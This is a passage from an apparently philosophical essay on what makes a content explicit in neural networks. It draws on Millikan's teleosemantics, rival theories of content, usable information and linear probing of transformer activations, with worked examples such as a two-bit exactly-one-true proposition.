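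$$0.5 - d_0 > 0 \quad \text{(binary)}, \qquad n_2 - 0.5 > 0 \quad \text{(primes)}.$$

For Roman numerals, suppose the inputs are the number of times each symbol occurs. A single neuron then can't tell even numbers from odd ones, whatever its weights. The numerals X, XI and XII differ only in the number of I's, and each extra I changes the weighted sum by the same amount. If the sum is above zero for X and XII, which are even, it must also be above zero for XI, which is odd. A network with a further layer of neurons could solve the problem.

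So once we fix the reader, the form of the numerals determines whether evenness is explicit for it, without any further decision by an interpreter. Similarly, grass is digestible for cows but not for people, and this depends on the grass as much as on the stomachs. Steiner is still right that we can't tell what is explicit from the vehicle alone, and the main attraction of the structural view was that we could. But this doesn't obviously undermine Fodor's explanation of how contents have effects, since that explanation always needed a mechanism that responds to the form.

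### Steiner's definition by function

Steiner's own definition still requires physical presence but not syntax. Under it, a system explicitly represents a content at a given moment if and only if a distinct physical structure in the system is active at that moment and the function of that activity is to carry the content. This resembles Dienes and Perner's definition, which Steiner criticises for leaving open whether the state may overlap with others and whether connection weights count.

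For Steiner, a vehicle can be distinct without having its own region of the brain, and its parts may be scattered. Distinct vehicles may also share neurons, as long as they differ as wholes. Steiner excludes only total overlap, where two contents have exactly the same active units at the same time, because then nothing physical distinguishes their vehicles. Weights that store many facts at once fail this test. They can still affect what the system does, so Steiner rejects Fodor's motto.

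A transformer makes the test hard to apply. The residual stream carries everything at one position in the same 768 numbers. If the vehicle is the set of active units, all the contents there overlap completely, and none of them is explicit. One could instead treat the part of the vector along each direction as a separate vehicle, but there are infinitely many directions, and something has to single out the ones that matter. Steiner suggests that if vehicles share all their parts with various others, we can tell them apart by when they are active, what they project to and how they are connected. If we extend this to the residual stream, directions are distinct when later components respond to them differently, so the test again depends on the readers.

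The word "function" raises the same issue. In the numeral 100110, the last 0 has the function of showing that there is nothing in the units place. It follows that the number is even, but in a machine that only adds numbers, it would be a stretch to say that the digit's function is to carry this fact. If an engineer connects the last digit to a lamp that warns an operator of odd numbers, it becomes much more plausible that the digit has the function of carrying evenness, at least for the lamp. On Steiner's account, we attribute a content to whichever structure best matches the role that the content implies. This does not quite settle the matter, because a researcher with a probe could do that for a structure that nothing in the network uses.

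## Millikan's account of the consumer, and what it implies about explicitness

Steiner's definition depends on a structure's function, which a researcher can't establish just by finding a structure that fits a content. The philosopher Ruth Millikan gave one of the best-known accounts of what determines function in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and "Biosemantics" (1989). On this account, function depends on history, and a state's content depends on how the parts of a system that use the state have come to succeed. If Millikan is right, what a state represents depends partly on what uses it. It is less clear whether explicitness also depends on what uses the state.

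### Functions and their history

For Millikan, a thing's *proper function* is roughly what earlier things of its kind did that helps explain why the kind still exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise. Only the pumping kept animals alive to have offspring with hearts, so only the pumping is the heart's function. A heart too damaged to pump still has this function, because the function comes from its history and not from what it can do now.

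Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, illustrates the idea with male hoverflies, which hover in one spot and dart after passing females. A male does not turn towards the female. He turns away from her and accelerates in a straight line that will cross her path. Females are all about the same size, so he first sees one at about 0.7 metres. She flies at about 8 metres per second, and he accelerates at 30 to 35 metres per second squared. Given these figures, he will meet her if he turns by

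$$\text{turn} = \theta - \tfrac{1}{10}\,\omega \pm 180^\circ$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of her image from the centre of his retina, in degrees, and $\omega$ is the speed of the image across it, in degrees per second. For an image at 60° moving at 100° per second, the formula gives 60 − 10 − 180, which is a turn of 130° to the other side.

Millikan thinks it very unlikely that the fly calculates with an inner statement of this formula. She calls the rule unexpressed, and in Dennett's terms the fly's grasp of it is tacit. Males follow the rule because earlier males whose nervous systems produced such turns caught females and passed those nervous systems on. An explanation of a turn is *Normal* (a term Millikan often capitalizes) if it explains the turn in the same way as those past successes. If a gust of wind spins a male to the correct heading, the turn has no Normal explanation, and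 Millikan counts it as an accident. Normal doesn't mean usual, since a sperm's tail is for reaching an ovum even though very few sperm reach one.

This emphasis on explanation also lets Millikan choose between rules that fit past successes equally well. Suppose no female had ever crossed a male's view at a clockwise speed between 500° and 510° per second. Every past success would then also fit a version of the rule with an exception, in which males ignore anything moving at those speeds. But the exception does not help explain any of the successes, so following it is not part of the mechanism's function.

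### From function to content

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Millikan's theory of content has two main parts. First, a representation always stands between a producer, whose function is to generate it, and at least one consumer, whose function is to respond to it. Natural selection or learning has fitted the producer and consumer to work together. Second, each representation belongs to a set, and a *mapping rule* pairs every member of the set with a state of affairs. A representation's content is the state of affairs that must obtain for the consumer to perform its function in the Normal way.

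Millikan used the hoverfly to discuss rule-following, but it also shows how a signal gets its content. The producer is the male's visual system, the consumer is the mechanism that turns his body, and the representations are neural signals that vary with $\theta$ and $\omega$. The turning mechanism survived because it brought males to females. When it did, a female was in the direction corresponding to $\theta$ and crossing the male's view at the rate corresponding to $\omega$. So the signal for 60° and 100° per second has the content that a female is in that direction and crossing his view at that rate. The pairing of signals with situations is a rule and not just a list, because a change in either number corresponds to a change in where she is or how she is moving.

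The male's success also depended on other conditions, such as females flying at about 8 metres per second. The encyclopedia describes a view, favoured by several of Millikan's interpreters, that the content includes only conditions specific to the signal. Females fly at that speed whether or not the signal occurs, so their speed is a background condition that the male relies on but that no state in him represents.

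Now suppose a bird crosses his view. It is much larger than a female but much further away, so its image is the same size, and it too is at 60° and moves at 100° per second. The visual system produces the same signal, and the male turns 130° and darts off. Everything inside him works as it did in his ancestors, but there is no female at the place the signal maps to, so the signal misrepresents the situation. He wastes his effort, and he may be eaten by a bird that might not otherwise have noticed him.

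Males also chase pebbles, and the target is only occasionally a female. On Millikan's theory, the signal's content excludes birds and pebbles because chasing them does not explain why the turning mechanism survived. If a signal instead represented whatever regularly caused it, this one would mean "a female or a bird or a pebble", and no chase could involve an error. Mann and Pain make the general point that a mapping relation in Millikan's sense depends on function and differs from natural covariance, which is all that the probe in the opening example relied on.

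### Three ways to depend on a consumer

Millikan's theory directly implies that being a representation depends on a consumer. If nothing in the fly had the function of responding to the signal, the signal would be only an effect of light on the retina. Likewise, if only a researcher's probe responds to some direction in a transformer's residual stream, the activity along that direction represents nothing for the network. (Some critics complain that the theory finds consumers almost everywhere, but that is a complaint about how easily the condition is met.)

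The theory also implies that content depends on a consumer. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* gives the example of vervet monkeys, which run up into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. The calls represent leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, because those are the dangers the responses suit. If a second troop made the first sound but responded by looking up, the same sound would mean a leopard in one troop and an eagle in the other. Papineau's *Is Representation Rife?* (2003) similarly concludes that biological states simpler than beliefs and desires have contents only relative to a system.

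It doesn't follow that explicitness depends on a consumer. Someone could accept Millikan's whole account of content and still use Steiner's definition of explicitness. The consumer would determine what a state represents, and that content would be explicit if a distinct active structure had the function of carrying it. On this view, it would be a mistake to ask which component the content is explicit *for*, even though a component helped determine it.

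The numerals show that content and explicitness can vary independently. In binary, 100110 stands for thirty-eight. In ordinary decimal notation, it stands for one hundred thousand one hundred and ten. So the content depends on who is using the numeral, but users of both notations can tell from the last digit alone that the number is even. On the other hand, the numeral stands for the same number for both of the binary devices described earlier, but by Kirsh's conditions its evenness is explicit only for the one that reads from the right. An argument from the relativity of content to the relativity of explicitness therefore needs another premise, which has to be about format:

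A content is explicit for a consumer only if the consumer's own limited operation responds to a feature of the state that varies with that content. Consumers of the same state can respond to different features.

The conclusion does follow with this premise. Suppose two consumers both depend on a state carrying a certain content. One reads the content with a single weighted sum, while the other needs a further component to transform the state first. The content is then explicit for the first consumer but not for the second.

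However, the argument depends almost entirely on the premise. The premise's first sentence is close to a restatement of what "explicit for a reader" means, and it fits with Kirsh's view that explicitness is about access. A philosopher who agrees with Fodor that explicitness is a matter of intrinsic form will reject the premise, and Millikan's theory of content gives them no reason to reconsider. The premise also applies equally well to readers that have no function, including the probe. Millikan's theory adds a reason to treat some readers as more important than others when asking what the network itself represents.

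The premise does not make explicitness trivial, because some consumers have several stages, and a content can matter to such a consumer's success without being explicit for the part that reads the state first. The fly's turning mechanism takes in a signal that varies with $\theta$ and $\omega$ and turns accordingly, so the signal's content is automatically explicit for it. If every consumer were like this, "explicit for a consumer" would just mean "content for a consumer". But suppose an engineer uses a two-layer network to light a lamp when a Roman numeral stands for an even number. Lighting the lamp is correct only if the symbol counts correspond to an even number, so evenness is relevant to how the whole network uses the counts, although no single neuron in the first layer can detect it.

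### Whether Millikan draws the conclusion

In the hoverfly paper, Millikan uses "explicit" for purposes and rules that a creature represents to itself. She argues that these can't be the most basic kind, because that would lead to the same regress that Smith's chess player illustrated. The regress shows that some rules must be unexpressed, but it doesn't bear on whether an expressed rule is explicit for one part of the creature and not for another.

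Millikan comes closer to the premise about format in the essay *Some Different Ways to Think*, reposted online in 2008. She argues that a full description of a representation has to include how it is articulated and what kind of mapping rule applies to it, as well as what it maps onto. For example, a simplified version of Chinese writing, in which each character corresponds directly to a meaning, could record many of the same strings of sounds as an alphabet for the same language. But changing a letter might produce a meaningless string, which only the alphabet can record. The two systems can therefore map the same thing and still divide it up differently.

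The dance of the honey bee is a more natural example. To state its content in English, we have to mention nectar, the hive and the sun. But no alteration would make the dance about something other than nectar, or about a location relative to anything other than the hive and the sun. So the English sentence has parts that correspond to nothing in the dance. The dance also has no negation, so a bee can't use it to convey that there is no nectar somewhere. Millikan is comparing different kinds of representation here, and does not consider two consumers that divide up the same dance differently. It seems natural to add, though, that the watching bees determine which alterations count, since an alteration that no bee responds to makes no difference. That would make format relative to a consumer.

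Millikan, in *Images of Identity* (1997), comes closer still. She asks what it takes for a mind to represent two of its representations as being about the same thing. It might repeat the same mental word, attach everything it knows about a person to a single "dot", or make the relevant neurons fire together. For Millikan, a feature marks sameness if the system uses it to control inferences that depend on a shared term. For example, a system can infer "A is smaller than C" from "A is smaller than B" and "B is smaller than C" only if it takes both premises to be about the same B. Using the same mental form twice is not enough, because someone might see the same apple twice, from the same angle and in the same light, and respond identically both times without recognising it as the same apple.

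Millikan applies this to the finding that, in cats and monkeys, cells responding to different properties of the same object fire in synchrony. Some neuroscientists proposed that the brain uses this synchrony to represent that the properties belong together. Millikan replies that the synchrony might be a by-product that plays no role in cognition. The brain can contain information about sameness without using it, just as black clouds carry information about rain although the sky doesn't think that it will rain. Like the researcher with the probe, the neuroscientist who records the synchrony may be reading information that the system itself doesn't use.

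On Millikan's account, two tokens count as the same mental word only because something treats them as the same. If one part of a brain paired representations by their form and another part paired them by their timing, the brain could mark Cicero and Tully as the same person for one part but not the other. This would be reader-relative explicitness, or something very close to it. Millikan allows that a mind might use different markers for individuals and for properties, but she attributes their use to "the cognitive system", a term as broad as Spitzer's "the system".

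"On Mentalese Orthography" (1993) applies similar ideas to the language of thought, Fodor's proposed system of inner symbols. Millikan claims there that a mental name exists only if its thinker has the competence to reuse it in a variety of correct representations (quoted in Dennett 1993, *Back from the Drawing Board*). She also treats inference through a shared term as the mark of representations in a stricter sense. For example, an animal might work out that lions are near its water hole by combining what it knows about its den. Dennett approves, partly because this explains why the parts of a representation matter without presupposing a grammar.

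Millikan writes that a correct logical reconstruction of an inference would have to make explicit the information that the reasoner tacitly presupposed. Dennett accepts this as a rule for reconstructing inferences, but denies that the mechanism has to make that information explicit. A philosopher can write down "females fly at 8 metres per second" as a premise of the hoverfly's behaviour, which makes it explicit for the philosopher, but nothing in the fly has to read it. Dennett's distinction and Millikan's point about synchrony both fit well with the view that explicitness is relative to a reader, but neither of them states that view in these passages.

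### Rival accounts of what fixes content

Whether content depends on the consumer is controversial. The standard example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. By Millikan's method, the frog's visual signal means that there is frog food at a certain place, because food is what the snapping mechanism needed to do its job. Critics have objected that the mechanism also needed the food to be free of infection and no crow to be waiting nearby to eat the frog, which would make the signal's content absurdly specific. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing such a signal only if it could respond to something that carried all this information, and nothing does. This reply relies on the signal's producer, the visual system. Millikan rejects the description of her theory as a pure consumer theory,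 though many interpreters have used it.

Nicholas Shea, in *Consumers Need Information* (2007), argues that Millikan's theory needs a condition on the input side. Scientists often explain an animal's success by the truth of a representation that guided it. For example, the male hoverfly caught the female because his signal was true. But if a signal is true just when the condition for success holds, this explanation is close to the claim that he succeeded because the condition for success held. Shea would therefore add the condition that a simple representation must also carry information about what it represents. A defender of Millikan could reply that the explanation is not empty, because it still identifies a particular condition, a female in a particular direction. If Shea is right, though, the probe's 95% accuracy matters more than it does on a purely consumer-based theory, because it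 is evidence that the vectors meet the input condition, though not that they have a consumer.

Karen Neander's theory gives the producer a larger role. On her theory, a sensory state represents what the sensory system has the function of responding to by producing that state. The frog's eye responds to things that are small, dark and moving, but not to nutrition, so natural selection can't have favoured it for responding to nutrition. The content is therefore that something small, dark and moving is there. The visual system also responds to the light that reaches the eye, so Neander has to explain why the state doesn't represent that light. She answers that selection favoured responding to the light only as a means of responding to the object.

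An imaginary case from Paul Pietroski shows how Millikan and Neander disagree. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only for this reason. On Millikan's theory the state represents the absence of snorf, though a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would run towards a red flag surrounded by them. On Neander's theory it represents red. Millikan accepts the consequence, and argues that we have to distinguish what a state represents from what causes it, because otherwise no animal could represent something as nutritious just by looking at it. Neander's answer seems more natural for the kimu, but it is not obvious that it extends to thoughts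 about things that can't cause sensory states, such as tomorrow.

Which of them is right matters less for explicitness than one might expect. Even if the producer alone determined that the frog's signal is about something small, dark and moving, one circuit might pick up that content in a single step while another needed further processing. Explicitness could therefore be relative to the components that read the signal even if content is not, though showing that content is relative wouldn't be enough to show that explicitness is too.

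Shea's later theory, from 2018, suits neural networks better than either. It applies to a system that produces some outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and conditions. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's survival must have stabilised the outcome, or someone must have designed the system to produce it. The mechanism must also include internal states with a relation to the world that it can exploit, such as a correlation or a similarity of structure. According to the encyclopedia, Shea does not rely on dividing systems into producers and consumers, and allows for systems too interconnected to separate into subsystems. A transformer may be one of these, since nearly every component both reads from the residual stream and writes to it. The claim that explicitness is relative to readers can survive this change, because it requires components with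 their own inputs and operations but does not require any component to be only a consumer.

### Whether training gives a component a function

A component of a neural network has no ancestors that survived because of what they did, so Neander's definition of function for physiology, which refers to natural selection and inherited traits, would not apply to it. But many teleosemanticists allow functions to have other sources. Dretske appeals to conditioning and Papineau to learning, while Justin Garson argues that a process can count as selection if it retains some things and not others, even if nothing reproduces.

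Networks learn by gradient descent. The training program runs the model on some text, measures the error in its predictions, and changes every weight a little in the direction that would reduce the error. For a neuron with weights $u$ that reads a normalised vector $\hat{x}$, the simplest version of the change is

$$u \leftarrow u - \eta\,\delta\,\hat{x}$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number and $\delta$ is the rate at which the error would rise if the neuron's weighted sum were slightly larger. If a larger sum would have reduced the error, $\delta$ is negative, and the change moves the neuron's weights towards the vector it has just read. So after training, the weights equal their random starting values plus a sum of the vectors the neuron has read, each multiplied by a number that reflects how much a stronger response would have helped or hurt.

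The neuron responds to certain states now because responding to them reduced error, which is the kind of history Millikan's theory calls for. Unlike natural selection, which operates on existing variants that do better or worse than one another, gradient descent calculates what a slight change would do and makes it without trying the alternatives. I don't think this difference is decisive, since the response's effect on the error still explains why the neuron has its weights. A theorist who insists on competition between actual variants will disagree.

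Millikan also reaches the same result another way. A rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something will avoid that taste afterwards. If it eats soap and then falls ill, it acquires the purpose of avoiding what tastes like soap, even if no rat has ever had that purpose and the soap was harmless. The purpose derives from the function of the inherited learning mechanism. The parts of a network could similarly derive their functions from the training program, which engineers designed to reduce prediction error. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* adds that a device with a derived function may be unable to perform it because the mechanism that produced the device was working in abnormal conditions. So a component could still have a function after a training run that went badly.

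Functions that derive from an engineer's design presuppose the engineer's intentions, so they can't help explain how representation first arose. They can still give content to a network's states. The entries in a calculator's look-up table also depend on what engineers intended, and they have contents that the calculator can use. But not everything in a trained network need have a function. Training may leave some weights close to their random starting values, and may produce some patterns only as side effects of others. Such a pattern would have no function, just as the noise of the heart has none, even if a probe could read it well.

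Even when a component has a function, training on text leaves it unclear what the content is about. A component that uses the information that Paris is a capital succeeds in training when the model predicts the next token well. The fact that Paris is a capital explains this success only because most people who write about Paris get it right. If most of the training text called Sydney the capital of Australia, a component that treated Sydney as a capital would reduce the prediction error. The vector may therefore represent only that the text treats the city as a capital. Or it may represent that the city is a capital, because that fact is ultimately what makes the prediction succeed, as Millikan might argue about the frog and its food. I find the first answer more plausible for a model that has learned only to predict text, and less plausible for one that has also received feedback on whether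 its answers are true. Both answers identify a proposition, which could be explicit for one component and not for another.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply teleosemantics to a recent dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that large models trained in different ways come to have similar internal representations because they all approach the structure of one underlying reality. They checked whether inputs that produce similar activity in one model also do so in another, and found that this agreement grows as models improve. Landau and Keren object that such agreement can't determine what any of the states represent. To determine that, researchers would have to identify which states are the vehicles of representation, explain how they contribute to success and failure at a task, and establish their causal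 role in the model.

They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who showed that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental agreement. Many of the reported effects disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, though some more local similarities remained. A researcher who uses a probe takes the same risk, since a vector with more numbers offers more chances to find a pattern that the model doesn't use.

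Landau and Keren follow Shea in holding that learning, design and stabilisation can all give rise to functions, so a language model may represent things even without an evolutionary history. They also credit Shea with emphasising the downstream consumers of a representation. The encyclopedia reports that he gives up the producer-consumer model, but the two claims are compatible if what happens downstream affects content even in a system with no clean division between producers and consumers. Landau and Keren's argument relies on learning in general, but whether gradient descent is the right kind of learning depends on details like those above.

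### Swampman

Swampman, whom the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined in 1987, is a problem for any theory that bases content on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical replica of Davidson. The replica talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But the replica has no history of selection or learning, so on Millikan's theory its brain states have no functions and represent nothing, which most people find hard to believe.

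Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition that Swampman has thoughts is mistaken. To be water is to be H₂O, so water that wasn't H₂O was never possible, even though people in the eighteenth century could easily imagine it. Likewise, if representation depends by nature on history, a Swampman with thoughts only seems possible. Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics is a theory of what representation is in the actual world, so a merely possible exception is irrelevant. Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first, but holds that he can acquire them as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from the results.

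There could be an equivalent case for networks. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained language model. (An ordinary copy is different, because it has its weights as a result of what they did in the original.) The accidental model would give the same answers as the trained one, but on Millikan's theory none of its states would represent anything. Shea's reply is less straightforward here than it is for Swampman, because a model with fixed weights doesn't learn from its surroundings. For it to apply, someone would have to train the model further, or at least keep it running because its answers were useful.

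If nothing in the accidental model has a content, then strictly speaking nothing in it is explicit either. But every neuron in it fires on exactly the same vectors as its counterpart in the trained model, so a component in either model can separate capitals from other cities with a single weighted sum only if its counterpart can. A model's history may determine whether there is a content to recover, but it doesn't affect what the model's components can distinguish. Researchers can therefore measure how well a given kind of reader could distinguish capitals from other cities without first deciding whether training has given any component a function.

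## Measuring how readable a proposition is for a given class of readers

The standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another is *mutual information*, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Let $X$ be an internal state and $Y$ a fact, such as whether the city in a sentence is a capital. Their mutual information is

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the fact before anyone looks at the state, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. If half of the cities in a dataset are capitals, the uncertainty beforehand is 1 bit, the same as for the toss of a fair coin. A state that settles the matter for every city leaves no uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit about the fact.

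Mutual information can't measure explicitness, because processing a state never increases the information it carries about a fact. The vectors at layer 20 of a transformer are a function of the vectors at layer 10, so taken together they carry no more information about the fact than the layer 10 vectors or the raw text. (The vector at a single position can gain information, since attention heads bring it in from other positions.) Yet later layers often make facts easier to read. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers trained linear classifiers to tell true statements from false ones. In small models such as Meta's Llama-3-8B, the classifiers predicted best from activity in the middle layers.

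Mutual information doesn't reflect this improvement because it sets no limit on what the reader can compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages carry a lot of information about the opponent's plans in Shannon's sense, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from them.

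### Usable information

Xu and colleagues fix a class of readers, $\mathcal{V}$, and ask how much the state helps the best readers in that class:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \underbrace{\inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big]}_{\text{best loss without the state}} \;-\; \underbrace{\inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]}_{\text{best loss with the state}}$$

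Each $f$ is one possible reader. It takes a state and gives a probability to each possible answer, and $f[X](Y)$ is the probability it gives to the correct answer. The penalty is $-\log_2$ of that probability, which is 0 bits if the probability is 1, 1 bit if it is a half and 2 bits if it is a quarter, so confident mistakes get large penalties. $\mathbb{E}$ averages the penalty over the dataset, and $\inf$ is the lowest average that readers in the class can reach or approach. In the first term, $\varnothing$ means that the reader receives no state, so it has to give the same probabilities for every city. The difference between the two terms is the *usable information*.

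Suppose that half of the cities are capitals, and that the probe from the opening example always assigns a probability of 95% to one of the two answers and that answer is right 95% of the time. The probe's average penalty is then 0.29 bits. The best guess without the vector has an average penalty of 1 bit, so the vectors contain at least 0.71 bits of usable information for linear readers, and more if a better linear probe exists. If only a tenth of the cities were capitals, the average penalty without the vector would be 0.47 bits, and a probe with the same accuracy and confidence would show only 0.18 bits of usable information.

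Xu and colleagues require every class to include readers that ignore the state, so usable information is never negative. If the class contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information. For smaller classes, processing the state can increase usable information. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the opponent's plans but makes it far more usable for people who read ordinary language. This can happen only if the readers could not have done the processing themselves. Rotating a vector does not help a linear reader, which could have included the rotation in its own weights, but passing the vector through a layer of neurons may help a lot.

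Usable information is also easier to estimate from samples than mutual information when the state has many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that, for simple enough classes of readers, the error in an estimate of usable information shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of examples. In practice, a researcher trains a probe and measures its loss on held-out examples.

The result is an average over a dataset, but the question about Paris concerns a single case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as an "observer-relative generalization" of Shannon's measure and also gives a version for single cases. This version compares the probability that the best reader gives to the right answer with and without the state. If half of the cities are capitals and the reader gives a probability of 0.99 that Paris is one, the figure for Paris is $\log_2(0.99/0.5)$,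 or 0.99 bits. If the reader gives a probability of 0.2, the figure is −1.3 bits, and the reader would have done better on Paris by ignoring the state. A layer could therefore make capital status highly usable on average while linear readers still got Paris wrong.

### A proposition about two bits

The reader affects the result. For example, let $a$ and $b$ be the outcomes of two fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1, and let $p$ be the proposition that exactly one of them is 1.

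| $a$ | $b$ | $p$ | $ab$ | $a + b - 2ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | false | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | true | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | true | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | false | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the state is the vector $(a, b)$. It determines whether $p$ is true, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear reader computes a score $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ and turns it into a probability that $p$ is true. Whatever the weights, the average score is $c + (w_1 + w_2)/2$ both over the two cases where $p$ is true and over the two where it is false. Since the penalty grows more steeply as a score moves further in the wrong direction, spreading the scores around this average only increases the loss. The reader therefore does best by assigning a probability of 50% every time. This gives a loss of 1 bit, the same as without the vector, so the usable information is 0 bits.

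A linear classifier can still be right in three of the four cases, for example by answering "true" whenever $a + b$ is above a half. It is wrong only when both bits are 1. But because its score rises with $a + b$, it is more confident in that mistake than in its correct "true" answers, and the mistake cancels out everything it gains. A probe can therefore be 75% accurate even when there is no usable information, which is a reason to be careful with studies that report only accuracy.

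A reader with a hidden layer can do much better. One hidden neuron computes $a + b$. Another computes $a + b - 1$ and outputs 0 if the result is negative, so its output equals $ab$, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. The reader then subtracts twice the second output from the first to get $a + b - 2ab$, which is 1 when $p$ is true and 0 when it is false. If the reader multiplies this by 10, subtracts 5 and converts the score into a probability, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.993 in every case and gains 0.99 bits. Larger weights bring the gain arbitrarily close to 1 bit.

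Adding the product to the state makes the vector $(a, b, ab)$. The linear reader can then compute $a + b - 2ab$ with a single weighted sum, so it too gains up to 1 bit.

| Reader | Bits about $p$ from $(a, b)$ | Bits about $p$ from $(a, b, ab)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (mutual information) | 1 | 1 |
| One hidden layer | up to 1 | up to 1 |
| Linear | 0 | up to 1 |

A transformer's feed-forward layer could make this change, with a neuron that computes $ab$ and adds the result to the residual stream. The product adds no information beyond $a$ and $b$, but $p$ would become explicit for linear readers in the next layer. This quantifies Kirsh's idea that computation makes implicit information explicit. The example also shows that a proposition can be explicit without any single coordinate holding it. A linear reader gains 0.31 bits about $p$ from $ab$ alone, nothing from $a$ and $b$, and up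 to 1 bit from all three together.

### Linear readers as a standard of explicitness

Many neuroscientists already count information as explicit if a linear reader can extract it. This standard goes back at least to *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007), which presented object recognition as a problem about the format of activity across a population of neurons. An object produces very different activity on the retina as it moves or turns, so the patterns for different objects are tangled together. According to *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012), a largely one-way series of computations turns this activity into a powerful representation in the inferior temporal cortex, late in the visual system.

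*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) explains that linear decoding matters because if a linear decoder can extract information from a pattern of activity, a single downstream neuron that received enough of the pattern could extract it too. Some neuroscientists call information "explicit" when neurons can read it out directly in this way. The same activity can be explicit about one thing and not about another. For example, a linear decoder can't read an object's identity from retinal activity, but *High accuracy decoding of dynamical motion from a large retinal population* (2014) reports that a linear decoder could read a moving object's position with high accuracy.

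*Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* measured information and linear readability separately. Mutual information gave an upper limit on what each neuron's activity revealed about an object's identity across different views. The researchers then tested how well a linear decoder could distinguish two objects using the neuron's responses to 23 views of each. Linear separability increased from the primary visual cortex to a later area called LL.

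Linear decoding only approximates what downstream neurons do. *Beyond linear regression* (2022) warns that a linear model can extract features that no downstream neuron could read. Recordings such as EEG combine signals from the whole brain, but no brain region receives them all, so "the only entity performing readout is the observer". Linear readers are a more natural choice for transformers than for brains, because every neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layer takes a weighted sum of the entire vector at its position.

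Even so, linear readers can differ greatly. *Compressed Computation* (2025) analyses a toy network for computing conjunctions like $ab$. A linear reader of its neurons can recover either a single input or whether exactly one of two inputs is on, which is $p$ again. Reading the single input takes weights no larger than 4, whereas reading $p$ takes weights of up to about 13. Many training methods penalise large weights, so a probe will tend to pick up the input rather than $p$. $p$ might therefore be much less usable for the class of linear readers with a limit on their weights than for the class of all linear readers.

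When explicitness is measured with linear readers, a fact can also become less explicit as a network runs. In the experiment with true and false statements, linear classifiers did worse on the later layers, which could mean that the information was gone or that it had taken a form they couldn't read. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) found that usable information about the context rose through some of the middle layers and then levelled off or fell. In the Llama models it was generally higher in intermediate layers than in the final one. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that, in five language models, the correctness of the model's answer was easiest to read between 56% and 70% of the way through the network. This may not be good evidence about earlier layers, though, because the shallowest layer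 tested in one of the models was also its best.

A comparison between layers needs a suitable baseline, too, because a probe may recognise capitals from their token vectors alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a remedy called conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021. A researcher trains one probe on the token vectors, $B$, and another on the token vectors together with a deeper layer, $H$. The quantity of interest is the improvement:

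$$\text{gain from } H = L_{\mathcal{V}}(B) - L_{\mathcal{V}}(B, H)$$

where $L_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the best loss that readers in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve with the inputs in brackets. Separate probes on the two layers can make the deeper one look worse just because it has discarded some information about the identity of the word, even if it has added information from the context. In the two-bit example, if $B$ is $(a, b)$ and $H$ is $ab$, the improvement is up to 1 bit for linear readers, although the corresponding mutual information is zero.

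### How much capacity a reader needs

Instead of choosing one class of readers, a researcher can increase the readers' capacity step by step and plot how the loss falls. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, base a score for explicitness on this curve:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\text{area between the curve and its lowest loss}}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\kappa_T - \kappa_1)(\ell^b - \ell^*)}$$

Here $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_T$ are the smallest and largest capacities, $\ell^b$ is the loss of a guess made without the state, and $\ell^*$ is the best possible loss. The score is 1 if the simplest reader does as well as any other, and 0 if the loss falls linearly from $\ell^b$ to $\ell^*$ as capacity increases. The two-bit vector $(a, b, ab)$ scores close to 1 because a linear reader can bring the loss almost to zero. The loss for $(a, b)$ stays at 1 bit until the reader has hidden neurons.

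Eastwood and colleagues report the lowest loss separately, as informativeness, so a state can be explicit without being very informative. They used photographs of a robot arm holding objects, in which seven factors varied, such as the object's colour and the arm's rotation. One of the representations they tested consisted of the true values of these factors with added noise. With neural network readers, it scored 0.99 for explicitness but only 0.89 for informativeness, because the noise had destroyed some information but the simplest reader could recover almost all of the rest.

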